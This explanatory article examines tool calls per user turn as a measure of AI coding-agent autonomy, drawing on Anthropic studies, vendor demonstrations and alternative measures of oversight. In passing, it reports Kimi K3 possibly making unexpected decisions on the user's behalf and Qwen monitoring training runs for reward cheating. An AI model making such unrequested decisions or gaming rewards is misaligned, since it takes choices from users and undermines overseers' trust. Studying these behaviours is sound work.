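# Tool calls per user turn as a measure of AI agent autonomy

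## How an agent's tool calls are counted between human messages

Tool calls per user turn is a count of the actions an AI agent takes between one human message and the next. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things an ordinary chatbot can't, such as search a folder, change a file, run a command or send an email. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and these are easy to count because the surrounding software logs them. Much of the published data concerns coding agents, which write and repair software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Companies and researchers report the count as a sign of how autonomous these agents have become.

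### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To open a file or start a program, it must emit a structured request that other software carries out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the request includes an identifier for matching the result to the request later, the name of the tool, and an input such as the path of the file to read. Each request counts as one tool call, however much or little the tool then does. Some reports call a tool call an "action".

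The harness is the software around the model. It provides the model with a set of tools, executes the calls, returns the results and controls when the run ends. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also includes managing prompts and context (the text available to the model at a given moment). Claude Code and Codex are both harnesses in this sense, though people tend to use the product's name for the harness and the model together.

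*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent handles a person's message. The harness combines the message with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the person or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness executes the request, adds the request and its result to the end of the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the person and no further tool call. Control then returns to the person, whether the message is a report of a finished job or a question.

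The smallest complete loop contains one tool call. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model requests the temperature, the application supplies it, and the model writes the answer when invoked a second time. The loop itself has no upper limit on calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it replies. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's kit for building agents does not cap the number of round trips unless a developer sets a limit.

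### Sessions, user turns and steps

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, studied logs of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers and divided them into sessions, user turns and steps. A session is the whole conversation, including the accumulated context of earlier messages, file contents and command output. Each session contains one or more user turns. A user turn is everything the agent does in response to one request, up to the next human message. It consists of steps, each of which is one invocation of the model plus any resulting tool calls. The person's message triggers the first step, and tool results trigger the later ones.

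The word "turn" is ambiguous on its own. Bolin uses it for everything from the person's input to the agent's final reply, but in Anthropic's developer kit it means a single round trip inside the loop.

Counting human messages also takes care, because a harness may apply the label "user" to a lot of text that no user wrote. Anthropic's kit passes tool results back to the model in user messages. Codex inserts a user message giving the working directory and the type of command shell before the person's first message. Counting every message with that label would give far too many turns, and so far too few calls per turn. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a study of coding agents that speed up low-level computing routines, therefore excluded tool results, automatic system reminders and text that the harness's scripts inject when the agent is about to stop. That left 162 human messages in 16 sessions.

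### A worked example

With both quantities in hand, the measure is a simple ratio:

calls per turn = tool calls ÷ user turns

In this invented example, a developer notices that a program swaps the day and month when it reads certain dates, and sends the agent one message asking it to fix the bug. The agent then takes six steps.

| Step | What the model requests | Calls | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
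| 1 | A search for the code that parses dates | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The contents of three files, in parallel | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | A run of the program's tests | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | Edits to two files | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | A second run of the tests | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | Nothing; it replies that the bug is fixed | 0 | 8 |

The model has to search first to get the names of the files. It can then make the three reads in one step because none of them depends on another. "In parallel" means only that the model issues the calls together. The first test run shows which dates fail, and the second confirms that the edits worked.

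That makes 8 tool calls, 5 steps with calls, 6 model invocations and 1 user turn, so there are 8 calls per turn. The number of invocations can change while the number of calls stays the same. If the model had asked for the three files one at a time, there would have been 8 invocations instead of 6, but still 8 calls.

Anthropic's documentation for its developer kit describes a similar repair, in which the person asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a particular file. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, makes an edit and runs the tests again. That makes five calls, also in one user turn. Part of the difference is that the person named the file, so the agent didn't need to search for it.

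### Averages and longest runs

Few people care about a single user turn. Published figures summarize thousands of them, in one of two ways.

One way to count is to average over turns, dividing all the tool calls in a set of logs by all the user turns. Turns in which the agent answers without calling a tool still count in the denominator. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Their data contain 1,996,558 tool calls and a little over 229,000 human prompts, or about 8.7 calls per prompt. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 10.8. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports an average of around 10 actions per prompt, though some prompts led to more than 100.

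These averages are close for three sets of logs from fairly different groups of people, but they don't represent a typical turn. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the median was 2 calls, and at least a quarter of user turns had none. The busiest tenth had 30 or more, which raises the average. The invented bug fix, with 8 calls, is therefore close to the mean but well above the median.

The second summary is the longest run in a session, where a run is a series of tool calls with no human message in between. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) applied it to 200,000 transcripts of Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The longest run in a transcript averaged 9.8 calls in February 2025 and 21.2 in August. Over the same six months, human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

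Suppose the developer in the example then asks the agent to save the changes to the project's history, which takes one call, and later asks what caused the bug, which takes none. The session now has three user turns with 8, 1 and 0 calls, so the average is 3 calls per turn and the longest run is 8. Ten more questions that need no tools would lower the average to below 1 but leave the longest run at 8. The 21.2 from Anthropic's employees and the figures near 10 in the other studies therefore measure different things, and comparing them does not show whose agents work more autonomously.

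### What "autonomy" means here

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "autonomy" to mean how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. An agent with low autonomy does exactly what a person explicitly asked for, while one with high autonomy decides what to do and how to do it, with little or no human involvement. The company says it uses the term informally, without a precise definition.

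Autonomy depends on both direction, meaning who chooses what happens, and oversight, meaning whether anyone is watching and able to step in. The two can vary independently. For example, a developer who dictates every edit and then goes to lunch has given a lot of direction but almost no oversight.

On this definition, autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", as Anthropic puts it, rather than a property of the model alone. The model affects it by stopping to ask a question or carrying on, and the user affects it by how they word the request and whether they check each action. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, which lets the harness execute every call without waiting for a person to confirm it. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics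 for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists similar influences and adds the sensitivity of the task and the agent's environment. Developers can more safely leave an agent alone inside a sealed-off container, where its mistakes do limited damage.

A product's default settings affect how much human oversight an agent gets, which is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several permission modes. In manual mode, the harness requires confirmation before file edits and shell commands, so the developer in the invented bug fix would confirm four of the eight calls (two edits and two test runs). In the mode that accepts edits, only the test runs would need confirmation. In auto mode, no calls would, because an automated check reviews the actions and blocks the risky ones. A confirmation is not a new message, so if the developer approves everything, calls per turn is 8 in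 all three modes, even though the number of human checks falls from four to zero.

Defaults also change. In February 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action manually unless they chose otherwise. That October, Anthropic announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions in most of its apps would start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who never changed their settings would then supervise the same model less closely.

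### The question in dispute

A count of 8 tool calls between human messages could reflect how much freedom the developer gave the agent, how much work the agent did, or which tools it had.

Each reading has some support. The count reflects freedom in that the agent took eight actions without another message from the developer, and a developer who wanted tighter control could have split the job into several messages. However, the permission modes show how much supervision can vary for the same count. The count also reflects work in that the agent fixed the bug, but only two of the eight calls changed the program, while four just found and read things and two ran tests. A harder bug would probably have needed more calls, but so would a less efficient search for the same bug. The count also depends on the tools, since a tool that opened several files at once would have reduced the total to six.

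All three readings can be partly true of the same number, so the argument is mostly about comparisons. If a team uses one product with the same tools and settings for six months and its calls per turn double, the tools are an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that people delegated more or that the jobs got longer. If one product averages twice as many calls per turn as another with different tools and defaults, any of the three could explain the difference.

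## The case for reading the count as a sign of autonomy

A developer who asks an agent to fix a date bug states a goal and little else. The agent picks the search term, chooses which files to open and decides what to change. Most of the agent's tool calls depend on results the developer hasn't seen and so couldn't have been specified in advance. A long run therefore contains many actions that the agent chose itself.

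The argument assumes only that, among agents with similar tools, those that make more calls between user messages usually settle more questions on their own. This can be true even if some calls take very little judgment, such as opening the second of two files that a search turned up.

The count is also easy to collect, since a company can add up the logged calls in every session without anyone reading the conversations or judging how hard the work was.

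The count also doesn't depend on how fast the model runs, whereas the time an agent works before it returns control does. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) reports that storing the new model's internal numbers at lower precision roughly doubled the speed at which it generates text. If the faster version makes the same 40 tool calls on a job, it spends about half as long generating text, so the agent would seem less autonomous if measured by time, even though the count is unchanged.

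### Longer runs on harder work

If the count reflects autonomy, it should rise when people give agents harder jobs and step in less. That happened among Anthropic's own employees between February and August 2025. In the 200,000 transcripts the company studied, the average longest run of tool calls more than doubled, to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell by a third, to 4.1. Anthropic also rated each task's complexity from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for expert work that would take people weeks or months. The average rose from 3.2, a level that included finding out why a Python program couldn't load one of its components, to 3.8, which included building and tuning a caching system that stores results for reuse.

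Each of these trends is ambiguous on its own. Runs can get longer because an agent keeps failing and retrying, and people may send fewer messages because they have started asking for smaller things. It's harder to explain all three trends that way, since the tasks became more complex while the messages became fewer. Anthropic concluded that employees were delegating more autonomy to Claude. Many employees also said in interviews that they had started with simple tasks and handed over more complex ones as their trust grew. One compared this to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now used for the daily commute.

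However, the mix of jobs also changed over the six months. The share of transcripts that involved implementing new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Building a feature probably takes more calls than explaining a piece of code, even if the person supervises both equally closely. Some of the increase in run length may therefore come from this change in the kind of work.

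Employees were also still checking the results. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers that August, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They described working back and forth with Claude and checking its output, especially when the stakes were high.

Later internal figures are some evidence that people had not simply become careless. According to Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled. If people had been neglecting the agent, the results should have gotten worse. The intervention figures don't continue the earlier trend in human turns, because the two August values (5.4 and 4.1) don't match and presumably measure different things.

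### Who makes the decisions

None of this shows who was choosing what to do. Anthropic examined that question in a June 2026 study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. The company excluded use through other firms' coding environments and software development kits, as well as "headless" use, in which someone runs a single prompt with no further conversation. Much of the excluded activity comes from automated pipelines. The remaining prompts are therefore more likely to have been written by a person, but the exclusions may also remove some of the most autonomous work.

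To find out who made the decisions, Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the sessions. This decision classifier lists all the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session.

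In the hypothetical bug fix, the developer made the main planning decision by asking for the repair, and the agent made nearly all the execution decisions. If the developer had named the file and dictated the new line of code, the developer would have made more of the execution decisions, but the agent might have made almost as many tool calls.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic then compared the number of actions that followed each prompt with the classifier's results and with a separate rating of the user's expertise.

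| Sessions | Actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All sessions | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |
| User rated a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User rated an expert at the task | about 12 |

The agreement between the classifier and the count is the best evidence that the count reflects autonomy, because they use different parts of the record. The classifier uses the content of the session and not the number of calls, while the count doesn't depend on what anyone wrote, even if the user dictated every call. If run length depended only on the agent's habits, there would be no obvious reason for runs to be twice as long when Claude chose the goals as when the user controlled the details. Differences between products can't explain the gap either, because all the sessions come from one product.

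The planning figure of 16 is more convincing than the execution figure of 8, because the 8 is partly a result of arithmetic. Suppose a user makes nine execution decisions and the agent makes one, so the user's share is 90%. If the agent then makes five more, the user's share drops to 60%, and the session no longer counts as one in which the user controlled execution. Sessions with long runs therefore tend to drop out of that group, whatever the user's style. The planning figure is less affected, since running another command rarely involves a new decision about the goal.

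A count of 8 is also not far below the overall average of 10, even though users in those sessions made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Presumably they had largely dictated many of the actions, since one prompt can contain a list of instructions. This weakens the basic argument, which treats every call after a message as the agent's choice. The classifier's evidence supports comparing averages across many sessions, but a single count of 8 is weak evidence of who was in charge.

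The classifier can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions and correlate with the automatic logs in the expected directions. It also says the classifiers are hard to validate at scale, because a session may be too long and complex to treat human labels as the correct answer.

### What experts hand over

Anthropic's expertise rating has five levels, from novice to expert. A model assigns the rating based on how exact the user's instructions are, which results they want checked, and whether the user corrects the agent more often than the agent corrects the user. The rating applies only to the current task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script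 must enforce.

The gap between 5 actions for novices and 12 for experts appeared within every kind of work and every band of estimated task value. In a regression Anthropic ran that controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each additional level of expertise was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. There are four steps from novice to expert, so if the increases compound, experts get about 41% more actions than novices doing comparable work (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the raw figures. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences in what experts work on and when, or in the models they use.

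On the autonomy reading, people who understand a task get longer runs because they can hand over more of it at once, and the agent gets further before it needs them. The success rates fit this. Verified success requires firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions reached it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, so the longer runs of more expert users were not just a sign of agents getting lost.

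Precise directions are one of the signs the classifier uses to identify an expert. An accountant who spells out every rule leaves the agent fewer choices than a beginner who asks for a script that "does the accounts", yet the accountant's prompt will probably lead to more actions. In this comparison, the number of tool calls per turn is a better measure of how much people delegate per message than of how much freedom the agent has.

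Very high averages are easier to interpret, because a user could plausibly dictate eight actions in one message but is unlikely to dictate 500. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, about 1 in 270 averaged more than 200, and about 1 in 2,300 averaged more than 500. In a sample of 400,000, that makes roughly 8,000, 1,500 and 170 sessions. These are averages over a whole session, so one long run among many short turns would not be enough to put a session in these groups.

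### The count as a workplace metric

Companies that buy coding agents can use the same logs to compare their own staff. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* rates each developer from 0 to 100 on how often they run AI through long sessions with many tool calls. GitKraken, which sells software for developers, wants to separate people who let an agent do "real multi-step work" from people who mostly ask it questions. The formula is:

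score = min(developer's intensity ÷ 90th-percentile intensity, 1) × 100 × maturity factor

Intensity aggregates the tool results logged in a developer's Claude Code and Codex sessions, counting only sessions with at least 10 tools used. The 90th percentile is the level that only the top tenth of the organization's active developers exceed, and the maturity factor is a setting that defaults to 0.75. If the 90th percentile is 500 tool results, a developer with 300 would score 0.6 × 100 × 0.75 = 45, which GitKraken labels "fair". A developer with 500 or more would score 75, the maximum under the default setting. GitKraken counts scores of 60 and above as strong and those below 25 as low.

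GitKraken defends the threshold of 10 tool uses as the natural bend in the distribution, above which sessions reliably involve multi-step work. It admits this is a rule of thumb. A developer who runs sessions with 9 tool uses all day will score below one who occasionally runs a session with 10. GitKraken also warns that a session with 50 tool uses that produces nothing scores higher than one that delivers a finished feature in 10, and recommends reading the score alongside a separate measure of output. The score excludes the coding tool Cursor because it doesn't provide suitable data on tool calls per session.

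The definition of the threshold matters too. GitKraken describes it in one place as 10 tool calls and in another as 10 distinct tools. The agent in the invented bug fix made eight calls with only four tools (search, read, edit and run), and it could have made hundreds of calls without using 10 distinct tools.

The threshold also applies to sessions, not user turns. If it means 10 calls, a session in which a developer asks ten questions that each take one call to answer counts as "agentic", even though the agent never works alone for more than a moment. The score is also relative to colleagues, so it would stay the same if everyone in the organization doubled their use. It can show who relies on agents most within a company, but not how autonomous those agents are.

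### Step limits in deployed agents

Teams that build agents use a closely related number as a control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. They asked how many steps or cycles the system could run autonomously before it needed user input. Among the 60 who answered for deployed systems, 47% chose "four or fewer" and another 21% chose "ten or fewer". The limits were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research projects.

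In the interviews, teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the model's planning was unpredictable and extra steps take time. Sixteen of the 20 had their agents follow a structured workflow. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. The agent completes each stage by itself but can't change the overall plan. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sealed-off environment with rigorous automated checks.

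So the people responsible for these systems do treat the number of steps as a way to control autonomy. A limit of four guarantees that the user gets involved soon, whatever the model would have done otherwise. (In the survey, a "user" could be another program, but over 90% of the deployed systems mainly served people.)

This is weaker support for inferring autonomy from a log. Pan and colleagues asked what a system could do, but an agent with a limit of ten steps may normally finish in three. The insurance system also shows that the same number of steps can involve very different amounts of freedom, since an agent decides less when it follows a fixed sequence of ten steps than when it plans the ten steps itself.

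### Runs of thousands of calls

AI developers use long runs to advertise what their models can do. Moonshot announced that Kimi K2 Thinking could make up to 200–300 tool calls in a row without human intervention. NVIDIA (2025) reports in its model card for the model that earlier models degraded after 30 to 50 steps. If an agent loses track of its goal after 50 steps, a person has to redirect it, so the longest run a model can sustain limits how much anyone can delegate to it.

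The 200–300 figure is an upper limit. Moonshot AI allowed the model a maximum of 300 steps on web-search benchmarks and 120 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The version in the company's public chat product made fewer rounds of calls to keep responses fast. Moonshot's example of deep reasoning, a PhD-level mathematics problem, took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

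In 2026 the advertised runs reached thousands of tool calls. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) features two long coding jobs. In one, the model sped up a small language model on a Mac, and in the other it overhauled an open-source program that matches financial trades. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (2026) describes an internal test at Alibaba in which its model optimized an attention kernel, a low-level routine inside language models, for hardware it hadn't encountered in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, came with an interactive research report on the history of AI chips.

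| Model | Job | Reported calls | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Speed up a small model on a Mac | over 4,000 | over 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Overhaul a trade-matching program | over 1,000 | 13 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Optimize an attention kernel | 1,158 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | Research and build an industry report | over 3,900 searches, page fetches and data pulls | not given |

These were demonstrations and internal tests that the developers chose to publicize, so they show what is possible rather than what is usual. In the coding runs, the small model on the Mac went from about 15 tokens (pieces of text) per second to about 193, and Alibaba's kernel ended up roughly 10 times as fast as a standard version. The Kimi K3 total is harder to treat as a single run, because the report went through more than 120 rounds of improvement and Moonshot doesn't say whether a person sent messages between them.

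The table also shows that calls and hours can diverge widely. Alibaba's run lasted almost three times as long as the one on the Mac but contained less than a third as many calls. The two Kimi K2.6 runs took about the same time, yet one had four times as many calls as the other. Ranking these runs by autonomy would therefore give a different order depending on whether calls or hours were used.

For real work, developers tend to report how long an agent ran rather than how many tool calls it made. Moonshot's own engineers had a Kimi K2.6 agent monitor systems and respond to incidents for five days, but the company doesn't say how many calls it made. Alibaba's team used Qwen3.7-Max to watch training runs for signs that the model in training was cheating to gain rewards. Qwen3.7-Max worked for over 80 hours, made more than 10,000 checks and flagged 1,618 cases, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's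 latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*. A check may involve one call or several, so the number of checks isn't a count of calls.

Moonshot AI warns that because Kimi K3 was trained with an emphasis on long, difficult tasks, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into minor problems or unclear instructions. An agent that carries on at that point instead of stopping to ask will make more calls before the next human message, and it will also have decided something that the user might have wanted to decide.

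## The case against, and the measures proposed instead

An agent that presses on past an unclear instruction makes extra calls because it is acting independently. An agent that opens files one at a time, or reruns tests that have already passed, makes extra calls too, and both kinds add to the count in the same way. A simple equation makes the problem precise:

calls per turn = work delegated per turn × calls needed per unit of work

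The equation is true by definition for any unit of work. Only the first factor concerns delegation. The second depends on the tools, the model's tendencies and the harness.

Suppose a repair takes 8 calls, as in the invented bug fix. A turn's count can double to 16 because the developer asks for two such repairs in one message (2 × 8) or because the agent now needs 16 calls for one repair (1 × 16). The count can even double while delegation falls, if people hand over half as much work per message to an agent that needs four times as many calls per repair (0.5 × 32 = 16). Attributing the doubling to either factor requires holding the other fixed or measuring it separately.

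Logs record calls and messages but not units of work, and sorting jobs by type only partly makes up for that. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting jobs, includes two labeled "Calculation". One took 7 calls. The other took nearly twice as many because it needed more reasoning about business rules. *Finch* also warns that these counts depend on the agent it used.

### Where the extra calls come from

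*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, describes the same problem with counting an agent's tools. One agent may have a single tool that runs any command, while another has separate tools for commands, tests and style checks. Both can do the same things, so the paper counts tools both as the model receives them and by what they do, to avoid "conflating interface granularity with functional coverage".

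The number of calls also depends on the size of the tools and on the harness. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that an agent with a command shell can bundle repeated operations that separate tools would expose one by one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the same five models averaged 22.0, 8.8 or 6.4 calls on the same questions, depending on the harness.

Agents also make some calls out of habit. tianpan.co's *The Filler Tool Call* (2026), written for people who run agents commercially, describes calls whose results the agent doesn't need. For example, an agent looks up a user's profile and uses nothing in it, or lists recent orders and summarizes them as "ok". These calls cost money, take time and make a run longer without giving the agent any more freedom.

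Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, came close to holding the first factor fixed. They gave seven models the same 100 software jobs, five times each, with no human help after the initial request. The median number of steps per run still ranged from 33 for GPT-6 Astra to 166 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. (A step can contain several calls, so the range for calls may be different.)

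Some models also finished more of the work than others, but that can't explain the whole gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference, yet Opus took a median of 160 steps. A company that switched from Astra to Opus could see its steps per turn rise almost fivefold without anyone delegating more. Each model had tools designed by its own provider, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the models' habits from those of their tools, but both belong to the second factor.

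### Timing the turns

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy timed user turns in Claude Code instead of counting the tool calls in them. It timed each turn from when Claude started working until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

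Anthropic notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. More capable models alone would probably have produced a jump at each release, so the company suggests that users were also gaining trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that the user base, which doubled by mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Either change would mean that the measure can move without any individual user delegating more or less.

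The company calls duration "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten a turn, and harder tasks lengthen it. Duration also splits into two factors, the work delegated per turn and the minutes needed per unit of work. Vrdoljak and colleagues' results show how much the minutes can vary on identical jobs:

| Model | Score | Median steps | Median minutes |
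|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 160 | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 166 | 40 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 137 | 100 |

Timing the runs ranks the models differently from counting steps, but it doesn't isolate delegation any better. Gemini took five times as many steps as Astra but only a few minutes longer, while Qwen took the longest with fewer steps than Gemini. These times include grading.

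Programmers on the forum Hacker News made this point more bluntly when discussing the Anthropic study. One wrote that a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer, would need over six hours for a task that specialized hardware could finish in 20 seconds. Another replied that the Claude models in question ran at similar speeds, and that correcting for speed wouldn't be enough anyway, because a smarter model can reach the same result with less text. On this view, the 99.9th percentile duration was a sensible way to capture the model, the harness, the choice of task and the user's trust together. That is a fair defense of duration as a summary of how people use a product, but a change in duration doesn't show which of these influences changed.

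Other commenters objected to relying on one turn in 1,000 when the lower percentiles showed no clear trend. One proposed comparing percentiles within cohorts of users, which would at least prevent data from new users from obscuring a change among people who had used the product for months.

### Adding human involvement

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* groups turns by their length and by supervision, measured as the share of time in which a person was actively involved. Supervision is low if that share is at most 30% and high if it is over 50%. The report doesn't define autonomy. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software companies, linked activity data from Claude Code to records of code changes on GitHub.

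The median turn in Jellyfish's data lasted 1 minute, which is also the minimum because the formula adds a minute to every turn. The 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of duration, but in 83% of turns above the 99.9th. The person therefore does little in most long turns, but one could not tell this from a log of calls or minutes alone.

Part of this pattern, however, comes from turn length alone. Someone who types for one minute in a two-minute exchange is involved half the time, but in a 94-minute turn they would have to be active for more than 28 minutes to leave the low band. The definition is also puzzling, because Jellyfish ends a turn as soon as a person does something. The company says it condensed turns into sessions to analyze supervision, so the share of time a person is involved presumably describes the surrounding session.

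Jellyfish describes the long-running agents as more productive. Turns above the 99.9th percentile averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times as many as turns below the 90th. But they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably produced less per minute. The agents spent some of that time waiting. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because an automated build and test process hadn't finished, and another that checked something every 10 minutes and produced no output.

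Long turns added about 11,800 net lines of code on average when lightly supervised and about 1,000 when highly supervised. Jellyfish can't tell from its data whether the highly supervised turns added less code because people were correcting the agent or because they stepped in on jobs that needed less code. It also can't distinguish a person who interrupts a run from one who adds useful context.

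### Approvals and interruptions

One can also measure oversight by what people do while the agent works. Anthropic found that as Claude Code users gain experience, their use of full auto-approve roughly doubles, but they also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Taken separately, the two measures would suggest opposite conclusions about whether experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

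Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Manual approval was the default at the time, which may account for some of the change.

Experienced users may also interrupt more turns because their turns are longer. If every user stopped the agent on average once in 200 calls, they would interrupt about 5% of turns that would otherwise have 10 calls and about 9% of those that would have 19, without watching any more closely. Interruptions per turn are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much happens in a turn.

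People also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Counting only human interruptions therefore misses many of the points where a person regains control.

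Approval settings don't show whether anyone is paying attention, either. One commenter in the Anthropic discussion runs Claude Code with permission checks off but often checks the window to see what it is doing. Someone else may confirm every action without reading it.

Counts of human interventions are more informative when they come from a controlled experiment. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is misbehaving and automatically corrects its course. In a live test that compared engineers' sessions with and without the system, it reduced human interventions per session by 4.2% and tokens by 5.3%. Such a test compares similar work over the same period, so a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the reductions. A measure that treated more activity as more autonomy would have recorded the drop in tokens as a loss of autonomy, even though the agent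 needed people slightly less often.

### Scoring single calls

All these measures require complete sessions, which Anthropic has for Claude Code but not for agents that customers build through its public API. An API request may contain the conversation so far, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session or see how the customer's system is built. It therefore couldn't measure the length of a run and studied individual tool calls instead.

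Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude read each one in context, including the standing instructions and the conversation history, and scored it from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. The autonomy scale runs from following explicit instructions to operating independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

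| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The health checks show the advantage of this method. An agent that runs on a schedule and makes one call each time has a very short run length, even though nobody asked for that particular check. A user can also dictate a long series of edits, each of which should get a low score.

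Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging a single one. Claude also has to infer the circumstances. Some of the trades may be simulated, and a person may review an agent's work later without the request showing it. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of calls. That figure is probably too high, because in Anthropic's checks Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

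Sampling by call also overrepresents agents that make many calls, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a hypothetical set of 90 customer-service jobs with 2 calls each and 10 coding jobs with 100 calls each, coding accounts for 10% of the jobs but 1,000 of the 1,180 calls, or 85%. If every coding call scores 5 for autonomy and every customer-service call scores 3, the average is 4.7 over calls but 3.2 over jobs. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sampled calls, but this doesn't mean that nearly half of agents write software.

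The second factor therefore still affects the average score, as a weight. If coding agents began to bundle five operations into each call, coding would make up a smaller share of the sample, and the average autonomy score could change even if every agent did the same work under the same supervision.

### Reading the agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, proposed a method that doesn't require running the agent at all. They inspect the orchestration code, the part of an agent's software that connects the model to tools, people and other agents. They tried it on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and rated five attributes:

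| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory or computing power | Sealed-off container | Internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consulted | Consulted about when to stop | Never consulted |
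| Observability | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs |

The first two describe the impact an agent could have, and the other three describe oversight. Many of the ratings come from particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven got the highest rating for human involvement, which means that their agents never consult the user. Agreement among the raters was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to only 0.30 for actions, because developers can add their own tools, which are harder to classify.

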